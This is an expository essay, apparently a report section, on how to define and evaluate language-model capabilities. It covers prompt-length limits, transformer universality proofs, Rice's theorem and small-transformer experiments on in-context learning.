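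Experiments support the idea that a prompt's length limits what it can specify. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) prove that the maximum length of arbitrary text a prompt can make a transformer reproduce grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Beyond that maximum, the share of texts that a prompt can produce falls exponentially. To test this, they optimised "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers fed into the model in place of tokens and can carry more information than the same number of words. For each prompt length, the models reproduced nearly all texts up to a certain length and quickly began to fail on longer ones. That length grew almost exactly in proportion to the length of the prompt.

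With soft prompts of the same length, the models could reproduce longer sequences when the tokens came from books than when they were random. Meyer and colleagues think this is because natural text has structure that the model can use, so the prompt needs to supply less information. When a short prompt produces a long and exact result, the rest of the information must have come from the weights.

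### When the prompt contains the answer

Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned this reasoning into a test of memory. They look for the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given text exactly, and count the text as memorised if it is longer than the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that prompts found by such a search often contain words from the text itself. A short prompt can therefore supply part of the answer and still pass the test, so its length alone doesn't show how much the model remembered.

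Skills raise the same difficulty. A prompt could list all 8,100 sums of two numbers from 10 to 99, followed by the question "What is 23 + 34?". A model that can find the right line would answer every such question correctly. This prompt passes Harding and Sharadin's two-part test, although they expect their conditional analysis to exclude prompts that let a model succeed just by repeating what the user has told it. Changing 23 to 24 changes the answer to 58, and changing "+" to "plus" makes no difference.

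Further changes to the test would show how the model gets its answers. If the tester changes one line of the list to 23 + 34 = 61 and the model answers 61, it is looking the answer up. A sum of three-digit numbers, which the list doesn't cover, would show whether it can also add. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) sets out a general method of this kind for models that process images as well as text. The method measures performance on a task with no help, with correct answers to the smaller tasks it depends on, and with false answers to them. Here, that would mean testing the model with no list, with the correct list and with a falsified one.

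When the answer is in the prompt, the model still has to find the right line and copy it, and its ability to copy is limited. Meyer and colleagues fine-tuned models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and then gave them longer ones. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short strings and dropped abruptly beyond a certain length, which varied by model.

A model that needs the list may be fine for a buyer, since the list can be part of the product. A safety reviewer, however, should care a great deal about how much the user has to supply. A user who must already have complete instructions for an attack gains little from a model that repeats them, but if the user can paste in a public textbook and get back a working plan, the model has supplied what the user lacked.

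Answers can also get into a prompt by accident, when someone tries many prompts on the same test questions and keeps the best one. Yu and colleagues show that a prompt that is long compared with the number of questions can work on those questions and fail on almost all others. They calculate that, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it takes about 195,000 questions in the worst case to be 95% sure that every prompt of up to 20 tokens has a test score within ten percentage points of its true score. For a single prompt chosen before anyone has seen the questions, fewer than 200 are enough.

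### What a capability claim should state

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines a capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". This makes the orthodox definition testable, because the "set of background conditions" it refers to must now be stated. Anyone who claims that a model has a capability should state the prompt budget (the length of prompt and amount of searching allowed), the tools, and the running time, including how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets. They should also disclose any examples, manual or part of the answer included in the prompt, and ideally give the score without them.

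Whether a model can solve a problem can depend on how many attempts it gets. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, define a capability by a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt. They count a problem as solvable if that chance is at least one in eight, which means that eight attempts produce at least one correct answer on average. They treat a problem as beyond the model if 128 attempts produce no correct answers, in which case the chance is probably below 2.3%. In one of their examples, a problem has five steps, and the model gets each step right 30% of the time. Its chance of getting all five right is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.24%, so the problem counts as beyond the model. But a user who could make 1,000 independent attempts and recognise a correct answer would succeed about 91% of the time.

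Claims about a minimum are fairly easy to check once they state their conditions. For example, anyone with access to text-davinci-002 could test in an afternoon whether it solves about 79% of MultiArith with the prompt "Let's think step by step", no tools and one attempt per problem. A claim about a maximum, such as "No prompt of up to 2,000 tokens gets the model above 90%", is much harder to check because it covers 10<sup>10,000</sup> prompts. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a working prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no fast method can settle the question for every model and task. Evidence for a maximum therefore has to include who looked for a better prompt, by what methods and for how long.

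## Does it matter that a prompted transformer can compute anything computable?

Computer scientists have proved that a single language model can carry out any computation if it gets the right prompt, writes out intermediate steps, and has unlimited memory and time. A claim that no prompt will get a model to do some task can still be true when those conditions don't hold. For example, a model that must answer at once can do much less.

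### One pass through the network

A transformer computes each new token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3. It keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text. Each layer updates these lists using attention, which takes a weighted average over the tokens so far, followed by some further arithmetic. A layer processes all the tokens in a prompt at the same time, so a longer prompt gets more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

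Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1, so one gate can take a majority vote. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve under two limits. The circuit's depth, the longest path from input to output, must stay the same however long the input is, and the number of gates must grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, assuming the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. A threshold circuit of fixed depth can add up a long list of numbers, which is most of what attention does, so it can simulate the transformer's layers one after another.

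Following shuffled cups seems to need more depth than this. Suppose five cups stand in a row with a coin under one of them, and the task is to find where the coin ends up after a listed series of 1,000 rearrangements (permutations). Going through the list one by one takes 1,000 steps. Combining neighbouring pairs all at once is quicker, because two permutations in a row amount to a single one. One round leaves 500 permutations, the next leaves 250, and ten rounds leave just one. Doubling the length of the list adds only one round, so the problem is in NC<sup>1</sup>, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

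David Barrington proved in the 1980s that every problem in NC<sup>1</sup> can be turned into one about composing permutations of five objects. A threshold circuit of fixed depth that could follow the cups would therefore give similar circuits for all of NC<sup>1</sup>, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ. If so, no transformer can follow five cups through lists of every length in one pass. (With four cups, circuits of fixed depth are enough.)

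The limit on one-pass transformers still rests on a conjecture about TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup>. AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not that one. In October, OpenAI proved that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was about how long certain hard search problems take, is false (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, which is about circuits that add and multiply numbers (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of OpenAI's results in theoretical computer science up to 7 October. They include a proof that random choices don't help programs with very little memory, but no title on the list is about TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup>.

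The limit also does not imply a length at which a particular model must fail, because it concerns lists that grow without end and real context windows are finite. Combining a million permutations in pairs takes 20 rounds, so a network with 96 layers has enough depth, in principle, for any list that fits in a window of a million tokens. This does not show that training would produce a network that works this way.

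### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought removes the limit on depth. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, each new line depends only on the previous line and the next item on the list. The model can work out each line in one pass, and it can make as many passes as there are lines.

A function is computable if some Turing machine can compute it. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer, described by Alan Turing in 1936, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, Turing machines can compute anything that any mechanical procedure can. Jorge Pérez and colleagues had already shown that for every computable function there is a transformer that computes it with a chain of thought. But their result allowed a different transformer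 for each function, so it didn't apply to prompting, where one model has to compute every function.

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Ruizhong Qiu and three colleagues at the University of Illinois fixed the transformer and varied only the prompt. They proved that there is one finite transformer, Γ, with the following property: every computable function φ has a prompt π<sub>φ</sub> such that, for every input x on which φ is defined,

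readout(generate<sub>Γ</sub>(π<sub>φ</sub> · tokenize(x))) = φ(x)

"Generate" is the usual process of producing tokens until a stop token, and the dot joins two strings. "Tokenize" writes the input in the model's alphabet, and "readout" extracts the answer from the end of the chain of thought. The same transformer is used for all functions. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input, and the input can be any length.

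These conditions rule out some trivial ways of making the theorem true. The transformer can't have memorised all the functions, because there are infinitely many and it is finite. The prompt can't list all the answers for the same reason. Tokenize and readout can't do the computing either, because their running time grows only in proportion to the lengths of the input and the answer, and some functions take far longer than that to compute.

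The proof works by making the prompt a program. Qiu and colleagues designed a simple machine with two endless tapes, A and B, whose cells each hold a 0 or a 1. A head sits over one cell of each tape. The machine can move a head one cell left or right, write a 0 or a 1, halt, or jump to another instruction depending on what the cell under a head holds. Programs made of these few instructions can compute anything that a Turing machine can. This one adds a 1 to the end of a row of 1s on tape A, with the head starting on the leftmost:

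```
0:  AR     move right on tape A
1:  A?0    if this cell holds a 1, go to instruction 0
2:  A1     write a 1
3:  #      halt
```

The prompt is a program like this, written in an alphabet of 23 tokens, and the chain of thought is a record of the program running. For a row of three 1s, the record would read "move right, jump, move right, jump, move right, don't jump, write a 1, halt."

The contents of the tapes appear nowhere in this record, so the model has to reconstruct them. If a move right counts as +1 and a move left as −1, the running total S gives the head's position, and attention can search for an earlier step with the same total. The difficulty is that attention produces averages, and an average also depends on how many steps it covers. The construction therefore computes two averages over the n steps so far, S/n and 1/n, and rescales the pair so that its length as an arrow is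 1:

(S/n, 1/n) → (S, 1) / √(S² + 1)

The n cancels out, so two steps at which the head was over the same cell give exactly the same pair.

The computational overhead looks modest in theory. If a two-tape Turing machine takes t steps, the length of the chain of thought grows in proportion to t. For a machine with any number of tapes, it grows at most in proportion to t log t. The transformer needs more precise numbers as the record gets longer, because pairs for different cells can be very close together. Qiu and colleagues prove that the number of bits needs to grow only with the logarithm of the sum of the input's length and the running time.

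Even so, Γ is very different from any commercial model. For a record of a million tokens, the proof guarantees only that the differences attention must detect are at least on the order of 10<sup>−30</sup>. Resolving differences that small takes about 100 bits, and commercial models commonly compute with 16 or fewer. Γ can also attend to the whole record, however long it gets, and its inventors specified its weights instead of training it. The theorem shows that this type of network can be universal with suitable weights, but not that pretraining produces them.

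Qiu and colleagues add that universality requires a chain of thought because, as an earlier paper had shown, transformers without one can't compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s). Parity is a weaker example than the cups, because the earlier result depends on how one idealises attention, and parity is within TC<sup>0</sup>, since threshold gates can count.

### Trying it on real models

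Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B. On its own, a deterministic model with a bounded context window can't be universal, because it has only finitely many possible states. Schuurmans therefore added an external memory. A short program fetched a prompt from the memory, inserted stored values into it, sent it to the model and saved the values the model assigned in its answer.

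Schuurmans wanted the language model to imitate U<sub>15,2</sub>, a Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. This machine is universal, meaning it can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape holds a suitable description of that machine. At each step, the model had to apply one conditional rule. In state A, for example, if the current symbol was 1, the machine should write a 1, move right and stay in A. Otherwise it should write a 0, move right and switch to state B. There are 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state ignores the symbol, which leaves 29 cases. Schuurmans tested them all, and the model got every one right. Because the software always picked the model's most likely token, the same prompt always gave the same answer, so those 29 tests cover computations of any length.

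Finding prompts that worked took effort. Several other models failed, and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable answers to "if, then, else" conditionals and had to rewrite them as "if, then". The surrounding program also handled much of the computation by storing the tape and moving the head.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the external memory and used the text itself as memory. They used an old model of computation called a Lag system, which works on a string of symbols. At each step it looks up the rule for the first two symbols, adds the one or two symbols specified by that rule to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. The Lag system they built to imitate U<sub>15,2</sub> has 2,027 rules. They put all the rules into a system prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and gave it each pair of symbols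 in turn, and it applied every rule correctly.

A chatbot normally adds each new token directly after the text it has just read. Here the model reads two symbols at the front of a string that may be very long, and its answer goes at the far end. Only 16 of the 2,027 rules add two symbols, but without them the string could never grow, and Schuurmans and colleagues prove that the system would then not be universal.

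It is also very slow. On a string of n symbols, moving the imitated machine's head one cell to the left takes 2n calls to the model, and moving it one cell to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, a move to the left takes 200 calls and a move to the right takes 980,400.

The same paper shows that a 4-gram model run in this loop is also universal. A 4-gram model is a table that gives the next symbol from the last three, a technique much older than transformers. So although Gemini passed a real test, a large enough lookup table could pass it too.

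*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 4, a Meta model with public weights. The researchers had previously obtained the result for a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google retired that version, so outsiders could no longer check it. For Llama 4 they used a smaller Lag system with 1,857 rules. An automated search wrote the system prompt and revised it based on the rules the model still got wrong. With the final prompt, Llama 4 applied all 1,857 rules correctly. The prompt contained the rules, so at each step the model had to find the right one and copy out its result, much as it could answer sums from a prompt that listed them all with their answers.

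### Networks that nobody trained

Lewandowski and colleagues also tested networks with random weights. Such a network can't follow a written prompt, so they gave it a codebook that converts each symbol of the Lag system into a list of numbers for the network to process, and converts the network's output back into a symbol. They trained the codebook on the 1,857 rules and never changed the network's weights. They tried three network designs, one based on attention, with 30 random starts for each. When the lists were 64 numbers long, all the rules worked in every run within 20,000 rounds of training, and sometimes after only about 1,000.

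They conclude that a language model is universal before training begins, so training doesn't make it universal. That is correct for the whole system, because the codebook handles one symbol at a time and can't carry out a long computation by itself, and the random network combines the two symbols.

But much of the success comes from fitting the codebook. The result of a rule is usually one of about 250 symbols, which takes 8 bits to write down, so the results of all 1,857 rules take about 15,000 bits. A codebook with 64 numbers for each of 250 symbols contains 16,000 numbers of several bits each, which is more than enough to store the entire rule table. Every round of training used all the rules, so success shows that the codebook can be fitted to this table, not that a random network has any tendency to follow rules. Fitting a codebook around a much simpler way of mixing two lists of numbers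 would be one way to find out how much the network contributes.

The word "untrained" is also an overstatement. In an ordinary language model, developers train the tables that convert tokens into numbers and the last layer, which converts numbers back into tokens. Training a codebook is close to training these outer parts and leaving the middle random.

In each of these systems, somebody had to supply the rules:

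| System | Where the rules were | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-U-PaLM 540B with external memory | In prompts kept in the memory | 29 cases tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | In the system prompt | 2,027 rules tested |
| Llama 4 | In the system prompt | 1,857 rules tested |
| Networks with random weights | In the trained codebook | 1,857 rules tested |
| 4-gram model | In its own table | Mathematical proof |

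### Universal and useless

Under the orthodox definition, a system has a capability if some prompt reliably produces it. If nothing limits the prompt or the running time, every system in the table has every capability that any computer program could have. The 4-gram model can play chess better than any human, because chess programs exist and a long enough prompt could contain one. This definition gives Llama 4 and a lookup table the same capabilities, so it can't help a buyer choose between them or a safety reviewer decide which to worry about.

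Lewandowski and colleagues draw a different lesson. They argue that because language models are universal, the failures other researchers have reported in planning and in logical or mathematical reasoning "cannot properly be attributed to inherent computational limitations" and are failures to find the right prompt. That is true, but a laptop with no software is also universal, and it would fail the same tests. Knowing that a model could run a planning program written by somebody else does little to answer whether the model can plan.

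The paper's more useful idea is programmability, meaning how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want. Training improves this greatly. A user can prompt Llama 4 in plain English but would need a specially fitted codebook to prompt a random network. On this view, worked examples and "Let's think step by step" make a model more programmable, and fine-tuning moves the work of prompt engineering from the user to the developer.

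Programmability differs between models and between tasks, as a measure of capability should. But Lewandowski and colleagues say training mainly adds a "natural language interface" to abilities that were already there, which leaves out the knowledge a model gains from training. Llama 4 can translate a letter into French when asked in half a dozen words. The 4-gram model would need a prompt containing a complete translation program, including a dictionary and grammar. Pretraining made the request easier to express, and it also stored knowledge of French in Llama 4's weights. The prompt length a task requires is therefore a rough guide to how much the model itself contributes.

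For the same reason, a safety reviewer has little to fear from universality alone. Anyone who already has a program for a harmful task can run it on an ordinary computer. The reviewer should worry about harmful tasks that the model can do with a short, easily found prompt.

The theorems imply that a transformer's architecture puts no computable task out of reach if the model can write unlimited steps. A reviewer therefore can't take reassurance from the argument that a network with a fixed number of layers can't perform a long calculation. That argument holds, if at all, only for answers given in one pass. Otherwise, evidence for a ceiling on a model's capabilities has to come from limits on resources or from tests of that particular model.

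### Rice's theorem

Another theorem seems to rule out specifications altogether. In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has that property. Ever producing the answer "yes" is one such property. The theorem doesn't cover features of the program's text, such as its length, which is easy to check.

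The proof rests on Turing's discovery that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a program that never answers anything lacks some property, and a function g has it. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P and, if P stops, computes g. This new program has the property if P stops, because it then computes g, and lacks it otherwise, because it never answers anything. An algorithm that could check for the property could therefore also determine whether P stops, which is impossible. If a program that never answers anything has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

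Qiu and colleagues construct a transformer that can run any program when given the right prompt, so Rice's theorem applies to its prompts. No algorithm can determine, for every prompt, whether the function the model computes from that prompt will ever give the answer "yes".

The theorem is about unlimited memory and time, so it doesn't show that nobody can specify what a general-purpose model can do. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, anyone can find out what a deterministic model will do with a given prompt by running it. Whether a program ever stops is also decidable when memory is finite. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2<sup>m</sup> possible states, so if it is still running after that many steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. This test is impractical when m is large, since 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in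 the observable universe. But the obstacle is the amount of computation, which a cleverer method might reduce, rather than a proof that the task is impossible.

Rice's theorem excludes only a single method that works for all programs, so people can still prove things about a particular program. Engineers can specify payroll software and check it against the specification, even though the theorem applies to the language they write it in, because they design the program to be understandable. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a blog post by a professor teaching the subject, contrasts such programs with neural networks. People have known how most well-designed programs work, or at least how they were meant to work, but with neural networks they can mostly only look at inputs and outputs. Language models are therefore hard to specify because nobody designed their inner workings,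 not because of Rice's theorem.

### Is a language model like a computer?

Makers of laptops and programmable calculators don't list the programs their machines can run. A laptop's maker instead specifies its memory, speed and instruction set, which lists the basic operations the processor can perform and the exact effect of each. Perhaps the supplier of a language model could do the same. Lewandowski and colleagues develop this comparison in some detail, with the text serving as memory, token generation as the processor, and the system prompt as the program.

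The comparison works well for resources. A supplier can state how much text a model can take into account, how fast it generates tokens and how many it may generate per request. These figures also limit what the model can do, whatever the prompt. For example, a service that stops after 1,000 tokens can't write out a 10,000-token proof.

The comparison with a processor works less well for the instruction set. In the Llama 4 experiment, the model did have an instruction set. The loop showed it only two symbols at a time, so it could receive just 1,857 different prompts, and the researchers tested them all. Used in this way, Llama 4 is as completely specified as a processor. In ordinary use, there are far too many prompts to test, and small changes in form can matter. Schuurmans found that "if, then, else" failed but "if, then" worked.

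The comparison with a processor fails most seriously because a language model already has much of the know-how in its weights. A processor adds and compares numbers, and anyone who wants it to translate French or find flaws in software must first get a program that does so. A safety reviewer can therefore judge the program and largely ignore the chip. A language model is more like a laptop sold with a vast number of programs installed and no index to them, some of which start only when the user types the right phrase. Describing that laptop by its instruction set and memory size would leave out the installed programs, which the buyer is paying for and the reviewer needs to examine.

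## How does a model pick up a task from its prompt?

A prompt can help a model identify something it learned in training, which is called task recognition, or give it a rule it lacked, which is called task learning. The two are hard to tell apart in a commercial model because nobody can search all the training text for everything that resembles a given task. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, so they know exactly what data each network was trained on.

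### Inferring which task it is

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) explained in-context learning as a by-product of predicting ordinary documents. A biography in an encyclopedia tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the rest well, a model has to infer from the first few words that the text is a biography. If a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", the same kind of inference makes "Polish" the likely next word.

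Xie and colleagues use "concept" for the hidden property that a document's sentences share, such as being part of a biography. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The first factor inside the integral is the probability of an output if a particular concept is the right one. The second is the probability of that concept given the prompt. As the prompt includes more examples, the second factor concentrates on the concept that fits them best, and the prediction eventually depends on that concept alone.

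A case with only two concepts shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the task is to label film reviews, and the examples in the prompt have their labels swapped, with "negative" on the enthusiastic reviews. Suppose that swapped labels made up 1% of such tasks in training and normal labels the other 99%, and that each example is nine times as likely under the swapped rule as under the normal one. By Bayes' rule, every example multiplies the odds by nine:

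odds of swapped labels after n examples = (0.01 / 0.99) × 9<sup>n</sup>

After two examples the odds are 81 to 99, a probability of 0.45. After three they are 729 to 99, or 0.88. The same calculation for other starting probabilities gives:

| Examples in the prompt | Prior of 0.01 | Prior of one in a million | Prior of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.00008 | 0 |
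| 3 | 0.88 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| 7 | over 0.999 | 0.83 | 0 |

A task that was extremely rare in training needs only a few more examples than a fairly common one. A task with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, however many examples the user supplies. If this is how language models work, a prompt can select any task in the training distribution, including very obscure ones, but can't add new ones.

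Real prompts contain abrupt jumps between examples that this calculation leaves out. No encyclopedia goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each jump is misleading evidence about what kind of text the prompt is. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the model's error rate still falls to the lowest possible level, provided that each example gives more information about the right concept than the jumps obscure. Longer examples therefore help. The proof assumes that the right concept is one of those in the pretraining data.

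"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tested its theory on an artificial language with five concepts, each a different set of probabilities for what comes next. The training data had 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. The trained networks became more accurate as the prompts gained more and longer examples. Examples didn't help networks trained on a single concept or networks tested on concepts outside the original five. Some of GPT-3's quirks also appeared. For instance, reordering four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. LSTMs, an older kind of network, did better than transformers on this language, so in-context learning doesn't depend on attention.

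### What the layers compute

Bayes' rule gives the best prediction under certain assumptions, but it doesn't explain how a model's layers compute it. The simplest mechanism researchers have found is the induction head, a pair of attention steps that continues a pattern by copying. Suppose a story mentions "Mr Tolliver" and later reaches "Mr" again. In an earlier layer, attention has added to each token a record of the token before it, so "Tolliver" is marked as following "Mr". In a later layer, attention at the new "Mr" picks out "Tolliver" by this mark and makes it the likely next token. This works even if the name never occurred in training.

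*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. It also notes that this learning makes a model's behaviour after a long context harder to anticipate. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies how training produces induction heads in two-layer transformers. In its simplified setting, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

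An induction head's copying procedure comes from training, but the link between "Mr" and "Tolliver" comes entirely from the prompt, so the head doesn't fit neatly under either task recognition or task learning. With this one fixed procedure, a network can pick up any number of such links.

Some procedures do more than copy from the prompt. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced a test that many later experiments adopted. Each task is a hidden list of weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the numbers in the input. With the weights 3 and −1, for example, the input (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives −1. The prompt contains several inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input such as (2, 1), for which the right answer is 5. The study used 20 weights per task and drew new ones at random for every training sequence, so a network couldn't succeed by memorising tasks.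 It had to estimate the weights from the examples, which is linear regression.

A single layer of attention can do this, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed. Gradient descent is the usual way to train a network: measure the error on some examples, then adjust the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For linear regression with N examples, starting from weights of zero, one such step gives this prediction for a new input x:

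prediction = (η / N) × Σ y<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> · x)

Here η is the size of the step, y<sub>i</sub> is the output of example i, and x<sub>i</sub> · x measures how well its input matches the new one, by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. Attention computes the same kind of sum, weighting each earlier token by how well it matches the current one. In the example above, the new input (2, 1) matches (1, 0) with a score of 2 and (0, 1) with a score of 1. With η = 2 and N = 2, the prediction is 3 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 5, which is correct. With less tidy inputs, one step usually gives only an approximation.

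The exact match holds for a simplified form of attention that omits the softmax, a step that turns the matching scores into positive weights adding up to 1. When von Oswald and colleagues trained single layers of this kind on problems with ten inputs, the learned weights matched their hand-built ones after a simple rescaling. Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent run for the same number of steps, and matched an improved version that also transforms the inputs between steps. When each input and its output were separate tokens, a two-layer network apparently used its first layer to copy each pair into one token and its second to take one step of gradient descent. The kind of copying that induction heads do may therefore prepare the data for other procedures.

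Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared trained transformers with standard statistical methods on problems with eight inputs. One-layer networks behaved most like a single step of gradient descent, though the match was loose. Those with two to four layers behaved like ridge regression, which fits the examples while keeping the weights small. Those with eight or more layers matched least squares, the textbook method for data without noise. The researchers could also recover intermediate results of such a calculation from inside a trained network. The estimated weights appeared several layers after the sums needed to compute them.

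When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the examples, the large networks gave nearly the same predictions as an exact Bayesian calculation. For this problem, the Bayesian answer is ridge regression with a penalty that depends on the amount of noise. The Bayesian and algorithmic accounts are compatible here because the algorithm is a way to compute the answer that Bayes' rule describes.

Researchers disagree about which algorithm trained networks use. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a faster method than gradient descent, one that also takes into account the curvature of the error. The choice of algorithm hardly matters for a specification, because all the candidates solve the same regression problems. Whether training finds a general algorithm at all matters more. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025),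 in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, proved that a transformer exists that can learn any function in a very broad class from its prompt, with an error that shrinks as the network and the number of examples grow. Like the theorem about a universal transformer, this result doesn't establish whether training finds such weights. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) also points out this gap.

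### How many tasks does it take?

The networks in these regression experiments had an unlimited supply of training tasks, but real training data contain a limited number. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks. They drew a fixed set of tasks, each with eight hidden weights, and trained a transformer on about 128 million sequences generated from those tasks. Each sequence had up to 16 slightly noisy examples. They then tested the transformer on tasks from the fixed set and on new ones.

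Two exact calculations served as comparisons. The first allows only tasks from the training set, like the flipped-label calculation with a prior of zero for everything else. It achieves the lowest possible error on those tasks but does badly on new ones. The second, ridge regression, allows any weights and is the best possible method for new tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the first calculation, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it gradually moved towards ridge regression. Training on more sequences from the same tasks made the network more specialised if the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, the extra training made it better at new tasks, even though it could have achieved a lower training error by specialising.

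So a network can solve tasks that had zero prior probability in its training data. The flipped-label arithmetic is still correct, but it has to use the prior implicit in the trained network, which can cover more tasks than the training data did.

A lack of capacity or training time doesn't seem to fully explain why the network generalised instead of memorising its training tasks. When Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network for four times as long, its threshold didn't move. They also compared their main network with a blurred version of the memorising calculation, which treats each training task as approximately right. The network did better on new tasks than this calculation did, even with the best amount of blurring. Capacity still affects the threshold. The smaller network's was lower, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and enlarging that network raised it. A larger network may therefore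 need more varied training before it generalises.

The number of tasks needed was roughly 16,000 for problems with eight weights, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. This is slow growth compared with the number needed to cover the whole space of possible tasks with closely spaced examples, which grows exponentially with the number of weights.

All the new tasks in that experiment came from the same region as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, also tested networks outside that region. They used problems with ten weights and scaled each list of weights to length 1, so every task is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten-dimensional space. They trained each network on tasks within a chosen angle of one pole, then tested it on tasks at every distance from that pole, up to the opposite one.

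Networks trained within a narrow angle did well only in their own region. Once the angle reached about 120°, networks did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, at least 55° from the nearest training task. With noisy examples, this change happened at about 135°. An exact Bayesian calculation based on the training region would rule out all tasks outside it, so it can't explain this result.

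The networks generalised to less new territory than "the whole task space" suggests. In ten dimensions, the region within 120° of a pole covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, so the networks had to generalise only to the remaining 6%. In three dimensions that region covers 75%, and the change still came at about 120°. The general networks resembled least squares, which the specialised networks outperformed within their own region when the prompt contained only a few examples.

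Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks on different combinations of angle and number of tasks, from 4 tasks to 2,048. With too few tasks, the networks didn't generalise even within their training region. With many tasks from a narrow region, they generalised only within it. They succeeded outside it only when the training tasks were both numerous and widely spread. The direction of the gap also matters. Goddard and colleagues point to another experiment in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all their training tasks. For example, if no training task depended on the tenth input, a task that depends only on that input would be at right angles to all of them.

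In *Pretrain–Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for the exact error to expect from a simplified transformer doing linear regression when its training and test tasks vary in different directions. From this formula they obtained a measure of how useful the training tasks are for the test tasks, which also predicted the performance of ordinary transformers. More varied training could help or harm, depending on how well the training tasks matched the test tasks. A network that will only face a narrow set of tasks may do better with training concentrated on them.

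### A new rule of a familiar kind

In all of these regression tasks the weights could be new, but the relationship was always linear. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on mixtures of different kinds of function. In one mixture, all the functions were linear and had 20 inputs, but half used every input and half used only two. The best method for one kind isn't the best for the other, but the network did almost as well on each as a network trained on that kind alone. Having to identify the kind from the examples therefore barely hurt its performance. A network trained only on functions that used two inputs did poorly on those that used all 20, although both kinds are linear.

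They then trained a network on straight lines and sine waves. It could continue either, but its predictions were erratic when the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave and both parts contributed substantially. It also coped with moderately unusual wave frequencies but failed on extreme ones. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of the billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. Under Bayesian inference, a few more examples would be enough to make a task that rare the most probable one. But 100 sequences in a billion may be too few for the network to learn the task during training.

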